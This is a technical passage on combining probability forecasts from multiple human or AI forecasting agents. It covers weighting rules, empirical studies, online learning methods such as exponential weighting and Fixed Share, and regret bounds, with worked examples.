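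In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights on 33 professional studies. They fitted the performance weights on 80% of the known quantities and scored the resulting forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. They won because their forecasts were about twice as informative, even though their statistical accuracy was lower.

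That test used Cooke's own combined score, so it doesn't show that the same weights would improve a Brier score. The experts may also have differed more from one another than AI agents do. A specialist who has never given a probability range before can be very overconfident, and a threshold that removes such people has much the same effect as dropping J when its variance is 6.

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) weight forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's score. A forecaster's contribution is the difference between the crowd's average score with and without that forecaster. Forecasters with positive contributions get weight in proportion to their contribution, and the rest get none.

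In the bill example, if the bill passes, removing A moves the average from 0.6 to 0.45 and worsens the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.30, so A contributes 0.14. Removing C improves the score to 0.06, so C contributes −0.10. B contributes nothing, because its forecast equals the average of the other two. The rule accounts for shared errors without estimating covariances, because removing a near-copy of another forecaster barely worsens the crowd's score.

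Budescu and Chen tested the rule on 1,233 people forecasting nearly 200 current events. It beat the unweighted average and weights based on each person's accuracy, and it also did well on professional economists' forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. They attribute the gain to people who consistently beat the crowd. A pool of over a thousand volunteers has plenty of weak forecasters to remove, but an operator with eight good agents may have few or none.

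The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams. *Comparing Trained and Untrained Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the United States* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles that weighted teams by past performance against ensembles that ignored it. The teams' relative accuracy kept changing, and teams occasionally submitted forecasts that were inconsistent with the reported data. Ray and colleagues concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice under those conditions, since one extreme forecast barely moves a median. Trained weights could still help where some teams had consistently performed well.

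The Hub is the closest of these cases to an ensemble of AI agents. Its members were automated or partly automated models that teams kept revising, and the operator had to publish a forecast every week without knowing which team would do best next.

### Evidence from AI forecasters

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison on AI forecasts, testing whether two weaker language models can together match a stronger one. They formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 ForecastBench models, each group with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they identified the model with the best Brier score and tried every pair of the others, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They fitted two coefficients for each pair on a random half of the questions and scored the result on the other half.

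| Rule for combining a pair | Pairs that match or beat the strongest model | Pairs that match or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Equal-weight log-odds pool | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The learned linear pool also scored better than the simple mean for 949 of the 1,121 pairs. Larger teams added little. At least one pair matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five.

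This result is weaker evidence against equal weights than it looks, because the conditions favoured fitting. Only two coefficients had to be estimated, from 500 or more questions, so estimation added very little error. The split was random instead of by date, so the coefficients were not tested against a change in the models or the questions. ForecastBench also includes questions with several related parts, and a split by part can put some parts of a question in the training half and others in the test half.

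Peng and colleagues also chose the strongest model and the eligible pairs by their scores on the test half. An operator can't do that, so shouldn't expect to identify the successful pairs in advance. This hindsight matters less for the comparison between learned weights and the simple mean, because both were measured against the same benchmark on the same pairs.

A bigger problem for interpreting the result is that the two coefficients don't have to add up to one. For one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a coefficient of 0.53 and GPT-4o with 0.13. If both models forecast 0.60, the pooled forecast is 0.40. Besides weighting the models, the fit corrects for their tendency to overestimate the probability of yes, which a simple mean cannot do.

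In all five groups where Peng and colleagues found the clearest gains, the best pair's coefficients added up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so the learned weights were also rescaling the forecasts. In seven groups made up mostly of newer models, the coefficients added up to between 0.99 and 1.06, so there was little rescaling. Learned pairs still matched the strongest model in some of those groups, but an operator with reasonably calibrated agents should expect a smaller gain than the headline figures.

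Peng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by recalibrating each weaker model on its own. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best learned pair in only 2, so recalibration alone doesn't fully explain the pairs' performance. The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, because each group had about 70 pairs to choose from but only about 12 single models. A simple mean with the same recalibration would have been a better control.

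Douven's two weighted forecasts have a similar complication, though both beat a simple average on the clean questions. The logistic regression, which gives each of the 15 models a coefficient, had a Brier score of 0.241, and the small neural network scored 0.264. The simple average scored 0.313.

The regression beat the simple mean by 0.072, but ignoring the models and always answering 0.5 would have beaten the mean by 0.063. The models were badly overconfident on these questions, so any method that pulled their forecasts towards 50% would have looked good. The regression also beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large differences on a minority of them.

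The regression did more than pull forecasts towards 50%. In 63% of pairs made up of one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the higher probability to the one that happened. The simple mean did so in 50% of pairs, the same as chance. Pulling every forecast towards 50% can't improve that figure, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Douven points to the pattern of errors as the source of the extra information. Models whose errors were more independent of the others' tended to get larger coefficients, positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy had almost no relation to the size of its coefficient (−0.08). Nine of the 15 coefficients were negative. These results fit the theory, but with only 15 models, the first correlation just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The training questions were also contaminated, and the models couldn't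 search for news, so the particular weights aren't worth copying.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) study a choice closer to the one an operator faces. They work at Mantic, a forecasting company, and asked how to divide five forecasts per question among five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model fine-tuned for forecasting. All five used the same supporting code and answered 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The team tried all 101 ways to divide the forecasts with no more than three from any one model.

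The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. Aitchison and colleagues then measured how much the score fell when they removed a model and chose the best team without it. On their scale, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points, even though Grok alone was only the third most accurate of the five models. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

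That is the example of G, H and J with real models, but the numbers are uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models' contributions as robust and their sizes as rough, but even the ranking needs more support. If the difference between two teams' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points per question, the standard error over 113 questions would be 0.94 points, and a gap of 1.7 points could be due to chance.

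Some builders already select agents for their low correlation with the others. Nostreambot, the best open-source bot in FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, finished 11th using the median forecast of several frontier models. Metaculus notes that it includes Grok for this reason.

In FutureEval's summer 2026 results, the team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, and Wilson reports that every team of 30 or more did too. In the spring analysis, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Accuracy began to fall beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50. The team of four scored best, but Metaculus warns that the data are too noisy to rank team sizes between one and ten.

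These comparisons are more realistic than the fitted-weight studies because Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions and tested the teams on another. The spring ranking used about 200 questions, which was too few to put the top ten in order but evidently enough to separate them from the bottom hundred.

A median of every bot also gives extra influence to whichever approach has the most entries. In spring, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, most of them with nearly the same prompt, so counting each bot equally was far from counting independent opinions equally. In an ensemble of nine agents like G plus the original J, weighting all ten equally gives a variance of 0.88. Averaging the nine first and giving J half the weight reduces it to 0.81.

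### Choosing a rule

For most operators, the sensible starting point is to select a small team of agents and weight them equally. The operator should first combine the forecasts of agents that share a model and most of their code into one forecast. The operator can then drop the agents that are clearly worse and keep four to ten.

A less accurate agent can still be worth keeping. Suppose an equal-weight team of k agents has an error variance of V, and a candidate has variance v and an average covariance of c with the team's members. Adding the candidate lowers the team's variance if v + 2kc is less than (2k + 1)V. For a team of G and H, a candidate with a covariance of 0.5 helps if its variance is below 2.9. If its covariance with them is as high as theirs with each other, its variance must be below 1.08. An operator can test a candidate without estimating any of these quantities by recomputing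 the equal-weight forecast on past questions with and without it and comparing the Brier scores, as Budescu and Chen do.

This search can also fit noise. Ten candidates form more than a thousand possible teams, and part of the top team's lead will be due to luck. Adding or removing one agent at a time, and keeping the change only if the gain persists on later questions, reduces this overfitting.

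If the remaining agents still seem to differ, the operator can fit weights and move only part of the way towards them from equal weights, which is called shrinkage. On the questions used to fit them, fitted weights look better than they will on new ones, by roughly twice the cost in the table above. Subtracting the cost once from the apparent gain estimates how much the best possible weights would gain over equal weights. Subtracting it twice estimates how much the fitted weights will gain on new questions. The best share of the distance to move is then about

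1 − cost / apparent gain

or zero if the cost is larger than the apparent gain.

Suppose ten agents have answered 300 independent questions, and fitted weights beat equal weights by 0.0065 on those questions. Estimation error accounts for 0.0045 of that, so the best possible weights would gain about 0.0020. The same error would make the ensemble about 0.0025 worse than equal weights if the fitted weights were used in full. Moving 31% of the way from equal weights to the fitted weights should instead make it about 0.0006 better. An agent with a fitted weight of 30% would then get 16%, compared with 10% under equal weights. The benefit is small, but so is the risk, and the 31% rises automatically as questions accumulate.

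Using fitted weights in full makes sense when there are only a few distinct agents, the agents have not changed, and there are about a thousand or more independent questions. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one rules out the most fragile solutions, but it also rules out the contrasts that Douven's regression exploited. Any recalibration should be a separate step, applied to the equal-weight forecast as well. Otherwise the operator may credit the weights with an improvement that came from correcting overconfidence, and keep adjusting them for no benefit.

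## Updating weights after each resolution

An operator can start with equal weights and adjust them each time a question resolves, instead of fitting them all at once on a batch of past questions. Researchers study such rules under the name "prediction with expert advice" and judge them by regret, which is the ensemble's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator chosen in hindsight, usually the best single agent. If the ensemble's Brier scores on 400 questions add up to 62 and the best agent's add up to 60, the regret is 2, or 0.005 per question.

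Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the field's standard textbook, prove upper limits on regret that hold for every possible sequence of forecasts and outcomes. The proofs don't assume that questions are independent or that agents keep their accuracy. They do assume that each question resolves before the next forecast, and most of them compare the ensemble with one agent throughout. (The next section uses tracking regret, which allows the comparator to switch agents.)

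### Exponential weighting

The standard rule is exponential weighting, also called Hedge. When a question resolves, the operator multiplies each agent's weight by exp(−η × loss), then divides all the weights by their sum so they add up to one. The learning rate η sets how strongly one result moves the weights.

In the bill example, agents A, B and C gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the bill passes, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49. At η = 2, the multipliers are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.38, and equal starting weights become 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18 after normalization.

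With log loss and η = 1, the multiplier is the probability the agent gave to what happened, so the update is Bayes' rule. The weights become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. An operator who started out thinking that one of the three agents was giving the true probabilities, and that each was equally likely to be that agent, would now believe with probability 0.50 that it was A.

The table shows the same Brier update at four learning rates.

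| Learning rate η | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

With a fixed η, the weights depend only on each agent's total loss so far. If one agent's total is lower than another's by L, its weight is exp(ηL) times as large. A very small η therefore keeps the weights nearly equal, while a very large η puts almost all the weight on the agent with the lowest total loss.

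Always following the leader can lead to large losses. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two agents. One has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Whichever agent is ahead loses 1 on the next question, so after 400 questions the follower has lost almost 400, while each agent has lost about 200. But if one agent is steadily better, the leader soon stops changing and following it works very well.

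### Why regret stays small under log loss

For log loss, the proof takes only a few lines. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i gave to what actually happened on question t. Multiply these probabilities together for each agent over the first t questions, add up the N agents' products, and call the sum S(t), with S(0) = N. Under Bayes' rule, an agent's weight on question t is its product so far divided by S(t − 1). The linear pool therefore gave the actual outcome a probability of

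P(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) pᵢ(t) = S(t) / S(t − 1)

When we multiply these over all T questions, everything cancels except the two ends:

P(1) × P(2) × … × P(T) = S(T) / N

S(T) is a sum of positive products that includes the best agent's, so it is at least as large as that one. Total log loss is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, a property that Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, call the chain rule. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

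ensemble's total log loss ≤ best agent's total log loss + ln N

With 20 agents, ln N is 3.0. The regret can't exceed that after 400 questions or after 40,000.

The starting weights need not be equal. If an agent starts with weight q, the ensemble's regret against that agent is at most ln(1/q), so its regret against an agent that starts with half the total weight is at most 0.69.

### Other losses

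The same cancellation works for another loss if the combined forecast never loses more than

−(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−η × agent i's loss)

on any question. The operator has to forecast before knowing the outcome, so one forecast must satisfy this limit both for yes and for no. If such a forecast always exists, the loss is "mixable" at that η, and the regret is at most (ln N)/η. A higher η gives a tighter bound, but makes the condition harder to meet.

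Log loss is mixable at η = 1, and the linear pool is the forecast that meets the limit. The Brier score is mixable at η = 2, but there the linear pool sometimes fails. The aggregating algorithm, which Vovk introduced in 1990 as a generalization of Bayesian updating, adds a substitution step that finds a suitable forecast. For the Brier score at η = 2 it is

p = ½ + ¼ ln [ Σ wᵢ exp(−2(1 − pᵢ)²) / Σ wᵢ exp(−2pᵢ²) ]

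with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest end.

For the bill, with equal weights, this gives a forecast of 0.579, compared with 0.60 from the linear pool. The score can be at most 0.183 if the bill passes and 0.340 if it fails. A forecast of 0.579 stays within both limits, scoring 0.178 if the bill passes and 0.335 if it fails, but a forecast of 0.60 scores 0.36 if the bill fails, which exceeds the 0.340 limit. The linear pool is guaranteed to stay within both limits only if η is ½ or less, so its regret bound is four times as large.

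Some losses, such as absolute error, are not mixable at any η. But for any convex loss between 0 and 1, the loss of the weighted average exceeds the limit by at most η/8 per question. With N forecasters and T questions, the regret is then at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. This bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T).

| Loss and combined forecast | Learning rate | Regret bound | 20 agents, 400 questions |
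|---|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss from 0 to 1, weighted average | √(8 ln N / T) | √((T/2) ln N) | 24.5 |
| Brier score, weighted average | ½ | 2 ln N | 6.0 |
| Brier score, substitution step | 2 | (ln N)/2 | 1.5 |
| Log loss, linear pool | 1 | ln N | 3.0 |

To use the first row, the operator must know T, the number of questions, in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that replacing T with the number of the current question makes η fall over time and roughly doubles the bound. AdaHedge, by de Rooij and colleagues, instead lowers η based on observed losses.

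The form of the loss strongly affects regret, as a coin-toss example shows. Suppose one agent always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 0, and the outcomes are 400 tosses of a fair coin. Under absolute error, any forecast has an expected loss of 0.5 per toss, or 200 in total. The luckier agent loses about 192 on average, so every weighting rule has an expected regret of about 8. Under the Brier score, the two agents' losses are unchanged, but a constant forecast of 0.5 loses only 0.25 per toss. Its total loss is 100, about 92 less than the luckier agent's.

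The ambiguity decomposition from the previous section explains this. Wrong weights can do the most harm when agents disagree widely, and under the Brier score that is also when averaging helps most. Under absolute error, averaging has no such benefit on yes/no questions, because the average forecast's error is exactly the average of the agents' errors. A similar argument, with many agents making random forecasts, shows that no rule can improve on √((T/2) ln N) in general.

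### Limits of a worst-case bound

A bound of 24.5 over 400 questions allows a regret of 0.061 per question, several times the gap between most good agents. Even the bound of 6.0 can be too loose to help. Suppose the best of 20 agents averages a Brier score of 0.15 and the other 19 average 0.16. Equal weights never do worse than the agents' average, so their regret after 400 questions is at most 3.8 without any learning. The 2 ln N bound becomes the better guarantee only after about 630 questions, and the bound with the substitution step after about 160.

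Actual regret is often much lower than the bound. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the √(T ln N) rate cannot be improved in the worst case but is "pessimistic" in many other cases, where following the leader can have constant regret.

Weights with low regret may still reflect luck rather than skill. If two equally good agents have score differences with a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, luck alone will typically separate their totals by about 2.6 after 300 questions. That gap gives the luckier agent more than 99% of the weight at η = 2, and 79% at η = ½. Regret stays small because it is measured against that same lucky agent. But if the two forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, averaging them equally would score 0.0056 better per question than using either one alone.

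The starting weights can also add a lot of error when there are few questions. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes a test on exchange rates in which Hedge combined a fixed model with a version that kept learning. The learning version alone would have raised the error by 65%, and Hedge gave it half the weight until the first outcomes arrived. The combination's final error was 5.8% above the fixed model's. When the starting weights came from a replay on earlier data, the combination matched the fixed model from the first forecast.

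### The best agent or the best mixture

Exponential weighting with a fixed η eventually concentrates weight on the agent with the lowest average loss, which may not produce the most accurate ensemble. In the previous section's example, the best mixture gave the largest weight to J, the least accurate agent, because G and H nearly duplicated each other. J's Brier score was worse by about 0.003 per question, so at η = 2 its weight relative to the others shrinks by a factor of about 400 over 1,000 questions, ignoring chance variation. Almost all the weight ends up on G and H, and the ensemble is less accurate than it would have been with equal weights.

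Under log loss, Bayes' rule never gives the ensemble a lower total loss than the best agent, because the sum S(T) can't be larger than N times the best agent's product. Koolen and de Rooij point out in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) that potentially valuable insights from the other agents then go unused.

For example, suppose questions alternate between politics and sport. One agent assigns the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 on politics and 0.5 on sport, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pooled probability of the actual outcome is always 0.7. Under Bayes' rule, the politics agent gains weight just before a sport question, when it is less useful, and the pooled probability alternates between 0.70 and 0.64. After 400 questions, the Bayesian ensemble has a total log loss of 159.7, the same as each agent's. The loss would have been 142.7 with equal weights.

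To compete with the best fixed mixture, the operator can use exponentiated gradient, which Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) analysed in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*. For the Brier score, the operator multiplies each weight by

exp(−2η(p̄ − y)pᵢ)

and renormalizes, where p̄ is the pooled forecast and y is the outcome. If the ensemble's forecast was too low, agents with higher forecasts gain weight, and the gain is larger when the ensemble missed by more. In the bill example with η = 1, the weights become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.26. Over many questions, J can keep a large weight because its forecasts tend to be high when G and H are both too low, and the other way round.

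The best mixture is at least as good as the best agent, so it is harder to match and the guarantees are weaker. For exponentiated gradient with N agents and T questions, the bound is √(2T ln N), or 49 for 20 agents and 400 questions. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook on these methods, gives a bound that depends on the actual size of the updates. If the ensemble's Brier score averages 0.15, this bound can fall to about 19, which is still nearly 0.05 per question.

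Online Newton step also accounts for how the agents' forecasts vary together. After each question, it computes a vector g with entries 2(p̄ − y)pᵢ and adds ggᵀ to a matrix A, which starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. It then moves the weights by a multiple of −A⁻¹g and projects them back to non-negative weights that add up to one. A plays much the same role as the covariance matrix in the previous section. For the Brier score and other losses with enough curvature, the regret grows roughly in proportion to N ln T instead of √T.

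A bound that grows more slowly can still be higher at realistic sizes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse another method with N ln T growth, which averages every possible mixture of agents, weighted by past performance. For the Brier score, its bound with three agents is 31 after 400 questions and 51 after 10,000, compared with 30 and 148 for exponentiated gradient. With 20 agents and 400 questions, its bound is 132, compared with 49 for exponentiated gradient. Methods of this kind suit an operator with a few distinct agents and thousands of questions.

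### Learning weights for the log-odds pool

The weights of a log-odds pool are harder to learn than those of a linear pool because one extreme forecast can dominate the result. Suppose one agent gives an event a probability of 0.000001, another gives it 0.5, and the event happens. With equal weights, the linear pool's forecast is 0.25, for a log loss of 1.4. The log-odds pool's forecast is 0.001, for a log loss of 6.9, and this loss grows without limit as the first agent's forecast approaches zero.

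*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that this rules out any useful worst-case guarantee. The paper's method must set the weights before seeing the forecasts, so with two agents, an adversary can make whichever one has at least half the weight confidently wrong. If the other agent is perfect from then on, the ensemble can never catch up with it.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every agent is calibrated. The adversary can still choose how the agents' forecasts relate to one another, but a calibrated agent rarely gives the actual outcome a very low probability. On yes/no questions, it gives that outcome a probability of 0.001 or less at most one time in 500. Under this assumption, they prove that expected regret against the best fixed log-odds weights grows no faster than √T log T. The result also holds if agents are only roughly calibrated,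 as long as none understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

On a yes/no question, the log loss of the pool changes with agent i's weight at the rate (p̄ − y)ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the agent's log-odds. The method uses these rates to update the weights by online mirror descent, a family of update rules that includes exponentiated gradient. Neyman and Roughgarden's version is designed to keep weights from getting too close to zero, because an agent with a near-zero weight would have too little influence if it turned out to be well informed.

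The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give an operator usable settings. For 20 agents and 400 questions, the step size in the proof is around 0.00005, which would leave the weights practically equal. The calibration assumption is also demanding, since the models in Douven's test were badly overconfident on questions they couldn't have seen.

A practical alternative is to limit every forecast to between 0.01 and 0.99 before pooling, which caps the log loss at about 4.6. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the loss is convex in the weights, so once it is bounded, ordinary gradient methods have √T regret without assuming calibration. But the operator loses any real information in forecasts beyond those limits.

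### Tests on real forecasts

*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) tested the aggregating algorithm on probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds. The data covered 6,473 English football matches with eight bookmakers and 10,087 tennis matches with four. For each rule, the table shows the largest amount by which its running total Brier loss exceeded that of the best bookmaker up to that point. The paper sums squared errors over all outcomes, so the tennis figures here are half the paper's, to match the Brier score for yes/no questions. The football figures cover three outcomes (home win, draw and away win) and are unchanged.

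| Rule | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average, same learning rate | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Weighted average, learning rate from its own bound | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| Bayes' rule with log loss | 1.06 | 2.33 |
| Follow the leader | 2.80 | 0.78 |
| Simple average | 2.54 | 1.90 |

The aggregating algorithm stayed within its bounds of 2.08 for football and 0.69 for tennis, and the tennis bound was fairly tight. The plain weighted average did slightly better at the same learning rate, although it has no constant bound at that rate. An operator loses little by skipping the substitution step, at least on forecasts like these. Bayes' rule did best on football and worst on tennis, perhaps because it updates on log loss while the table reports Brier loss.

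All these differences are tiny per match. The simple average's 1.90, for example, is only 0.0002 per tennis match. Bookmakers can see each other's odds, so there was probably little to gain from weighting them well. The test is good evidence that the bounds hold in practice, but it does little to show that learned weights matter.

*Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) reports a later football test with nine bookmakers. The combined forecast ended with negative regret, meaning it beat the best bookmaker. This can happen under the Brier score, as the coin example shows.

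Learned weights worked less well with amateur forecasters. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) used data from an online contest in which people gave probabilities for 1,319 American football games over five seasons. Each forecast scored 100 − 400 × its Brier score, so higher is better, a forecast of 0.5 scores zero, and a difference of 400 points equals one unit of total Brier loss.

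| Season | Entrants | Best entrant | Simple average | Exponential weighting | Exponentiated gradient | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 625 | 3,185 | 2,561 | 2,875 | 2,827 | 2,979 |
| 2001 | 786 | 3,445 | 2,574 | 2,644 | 2,563 | 2,660 |
| 2002 | 1,257 | 3,339 | 2,562 | 2,505 | 2,616 | 2,627 |
| 2003 | 1,969 | 4,218 | 3,298 | 3,442 | 3,371 | 3,498 |
| 2004 | 2,231 | 3,747 | 3,371 | 3,346 | 3,137 | 3,456 |

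Exponential weighting and exponentiated gradient each beat the simple average in three of the five seasons. Dani and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using the 2000 to 2003 seasons, so only 2004 tests them on new data. Both did worse than the simple average that year. The researchers attribute this to some aggressive entrants who did well in the first games, gained a lot of weight and then did badly.

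The theoretical regret bounds were loose here because there were far more entrants than games. For 2004, even the tightest Brier bound, (ln N)/2, allows a regret of about 1,540 points, while the simple average finished only 376 points behind the best entrant. The simple average does no learning, yet its regret was within that bound in every season.

The simple average did well although most entrants did not. The median entrant scored below zero every season, worse than answering 0.5 to every question, mainly because of too many extreme forecasts. Averaging smoothed these out. In a separate test on roughly 100 people who had entered every season in the period tested, the simple average beat the best of them over both three and four seasons. A rule that converged on the best individual would therefore have scored lower than equal weights.

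The most consistent method was the variance rule, which beat the simple average in all five seasons and has no settings to tune. It assumes that each person's forecasts scatter around the true probabilities, estimates the variance of that scatter from their distance to the pooled forecast, and weights each person by the inverse of the variance. It doesn't use outcomes, so early luck can't distort its weights. But, like WOMAC's reference scores, it rewards closeness to the consensus, which is risky when agents share models. It also lost to the simple average in two of the three multi-season tests.

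There is less evidence on AI forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one system, found that averaging several independent forecasts was critical to accuracy and that minor variations on averaging did not meaningfully improve it. However, repeated forecasts from one system should be about equally good, so there is little to gain from weighting them by track record. Weighting has more room to improve accuracy when the agents are built on different models.

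Dani and colleagues suggest running exponential weighting on top of several combination methods, and this is probably the safest way to use it. The operator treats the equal-weight forecast as an extra agent and gives it half the starting weight. With the Brier score, η = 2 and the substitution step, the ensemble's total loss then exceeds that of equal weights by at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. If the other half is split evenly among 20 agents, the regret against the best of them is at most (ln 40)/2, or about 1.8, compared with 1.5 without the extra agent. The operator can add a forecast with fitted weights in the same way, so the ensemble can benefit from a good mixture without relying on it.

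## Following a best agent that changes

Suppose agents A and B start with equal weight, and A's Brier score is 0.05 better than B's on each of 200 questions, then B's is 0.05 better on each of the next 200. Under exponential weighting with η = 2, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of exp(0.1) per question, so after 200 questions A has about 500 million times B's weight. The ratio then shrinks by the same factor per question, so B needs all of the next 200 questions to regain equal weight, and for most of them the ensemble's forecast is nearly the same as A's.

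*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* calls this an intrinsic consequence of multiplying weights, because an agent's future influence stays proportional to its weight even when that weight has almost vanished. The usual remedy is Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s. After each question, every agent gives a small share of its weight, called the switch rate (α), to the others. The table shows B's weight after the change.

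| Questions since the change | Exponential weighting | Fixed Share, α = 0.1% | Fixed Share, α = 1% | Fixed Share, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.000000006 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.0000003 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Extra loss, all 400 questions | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.2 |

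B's weight catches up with A's after 18 questions at α = 1% and after 40 at α = 0.1%. At α = 10% it catches up after four, but the better agent never gets more than about 60% of the weight. The last row is the weighted average of the two agents' losses minus the loss of whichever agent was better at the time. Exponential weighting scores 10.0 on that row, the same as equal weights would, so learning from the agents' losses did not improve its result over the whole record.

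### Fixed Share and its price

With N agents, the procedure is:

1. Start every agent at a weight of 1/N.
2. Combine the forecasts using the current weights.
3. When the question resolves, multiply each weight by exp(−η × loss) and divide by the sum, as in exponential weighting. Call the results vᵢ.
4. Set each agent's new weight to (1 − α)vᵢ + α(1 − vᵢ)/(N − 1).

In the bill example, step 3 gave agents A, B and C weights of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. With α = 10%, step 4 changes them to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. No weight can fall below α/(N − 1), which is about 0.0005 for 20 agents and α = 1%. Recovery takes longer in a larger ensemble because each agent receives less of the shared weight. If the other 18 agents always do as badly as the worse of A and B, B needs about 45 questions to catch up, compared with 18 when A and B are the only agents.

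Some papers split the shared weight among all N agents, including the one it came from, instead of only among the others. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) notes that the two versions are equivalent after rescaling α and have essentially the same guarantee.

The guarantee concerns tracking regret, which *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) defines as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best sequence of agents with a limited number of switches. The proof uses the previous section's result that, under log loss with η = 1, the regret against an agent with starting weight q is at most ln(1/q).

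Treat every possible sequence of agents as an agent in its own right. One sequence might use A for questions 1 to 200 and B for the rest. Give each sequence a starting weight by imagining that it was drawn at random. The first agent is equally likely to be any of the N. After each question, the sequence stays with the same agent with probability 1 − α, and moves to any particular other agent with probability α/(N − 1). A sequence with k switches over T questions then has a starting weight of

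(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))ᵏ × (1 − α)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵏ

Applying Bayes' rule to all these sequences gives the same forecasts as Fixed Share. An agent's weight is the total weight of the sequences that currently use it, and step 4 accounts for the random move between agents from one question to the next. There are 20⁴⁰⁰ sequences for 20 agents and 400 questions, but the operator only has to store 20 weights.

Taking minus the logarithm of the starting weight gives the regret bound. The bound is lowest when α = k/(T − 1), the actual frequency of switches, and is then

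[ln N + k ln(N − 1) + (T − 1) H(k/(T − 1))] / η

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the binary entropy. The first term is the cost of finding the first agent, the second is the cost of finding each new one, and the third is the cost of not knowing when the switches happen. Dividing by η extends the result to other mixable losses, including the Brier score at η = 2 with the substitution step. The table gives the bound for that case over 400 questions.

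| Switches | Bound, 5 agents | Bound, 20 agents | Gain per question needed to justify switching, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | n/a |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 31.1 | 39.6 | 0.095 |

With three switches and 20 agents, the bound is 14.7, compared with 1.5 for matching the best single agent. Under these guarantees, the best sequence is the better target only if it beats the best single agent by at least about 0.033 per question, which is a large gap between good agents. Cutting the ensemble from 20 agents to five lowers the bound only to 11.7, because most of it comes from not knowing when to switch.

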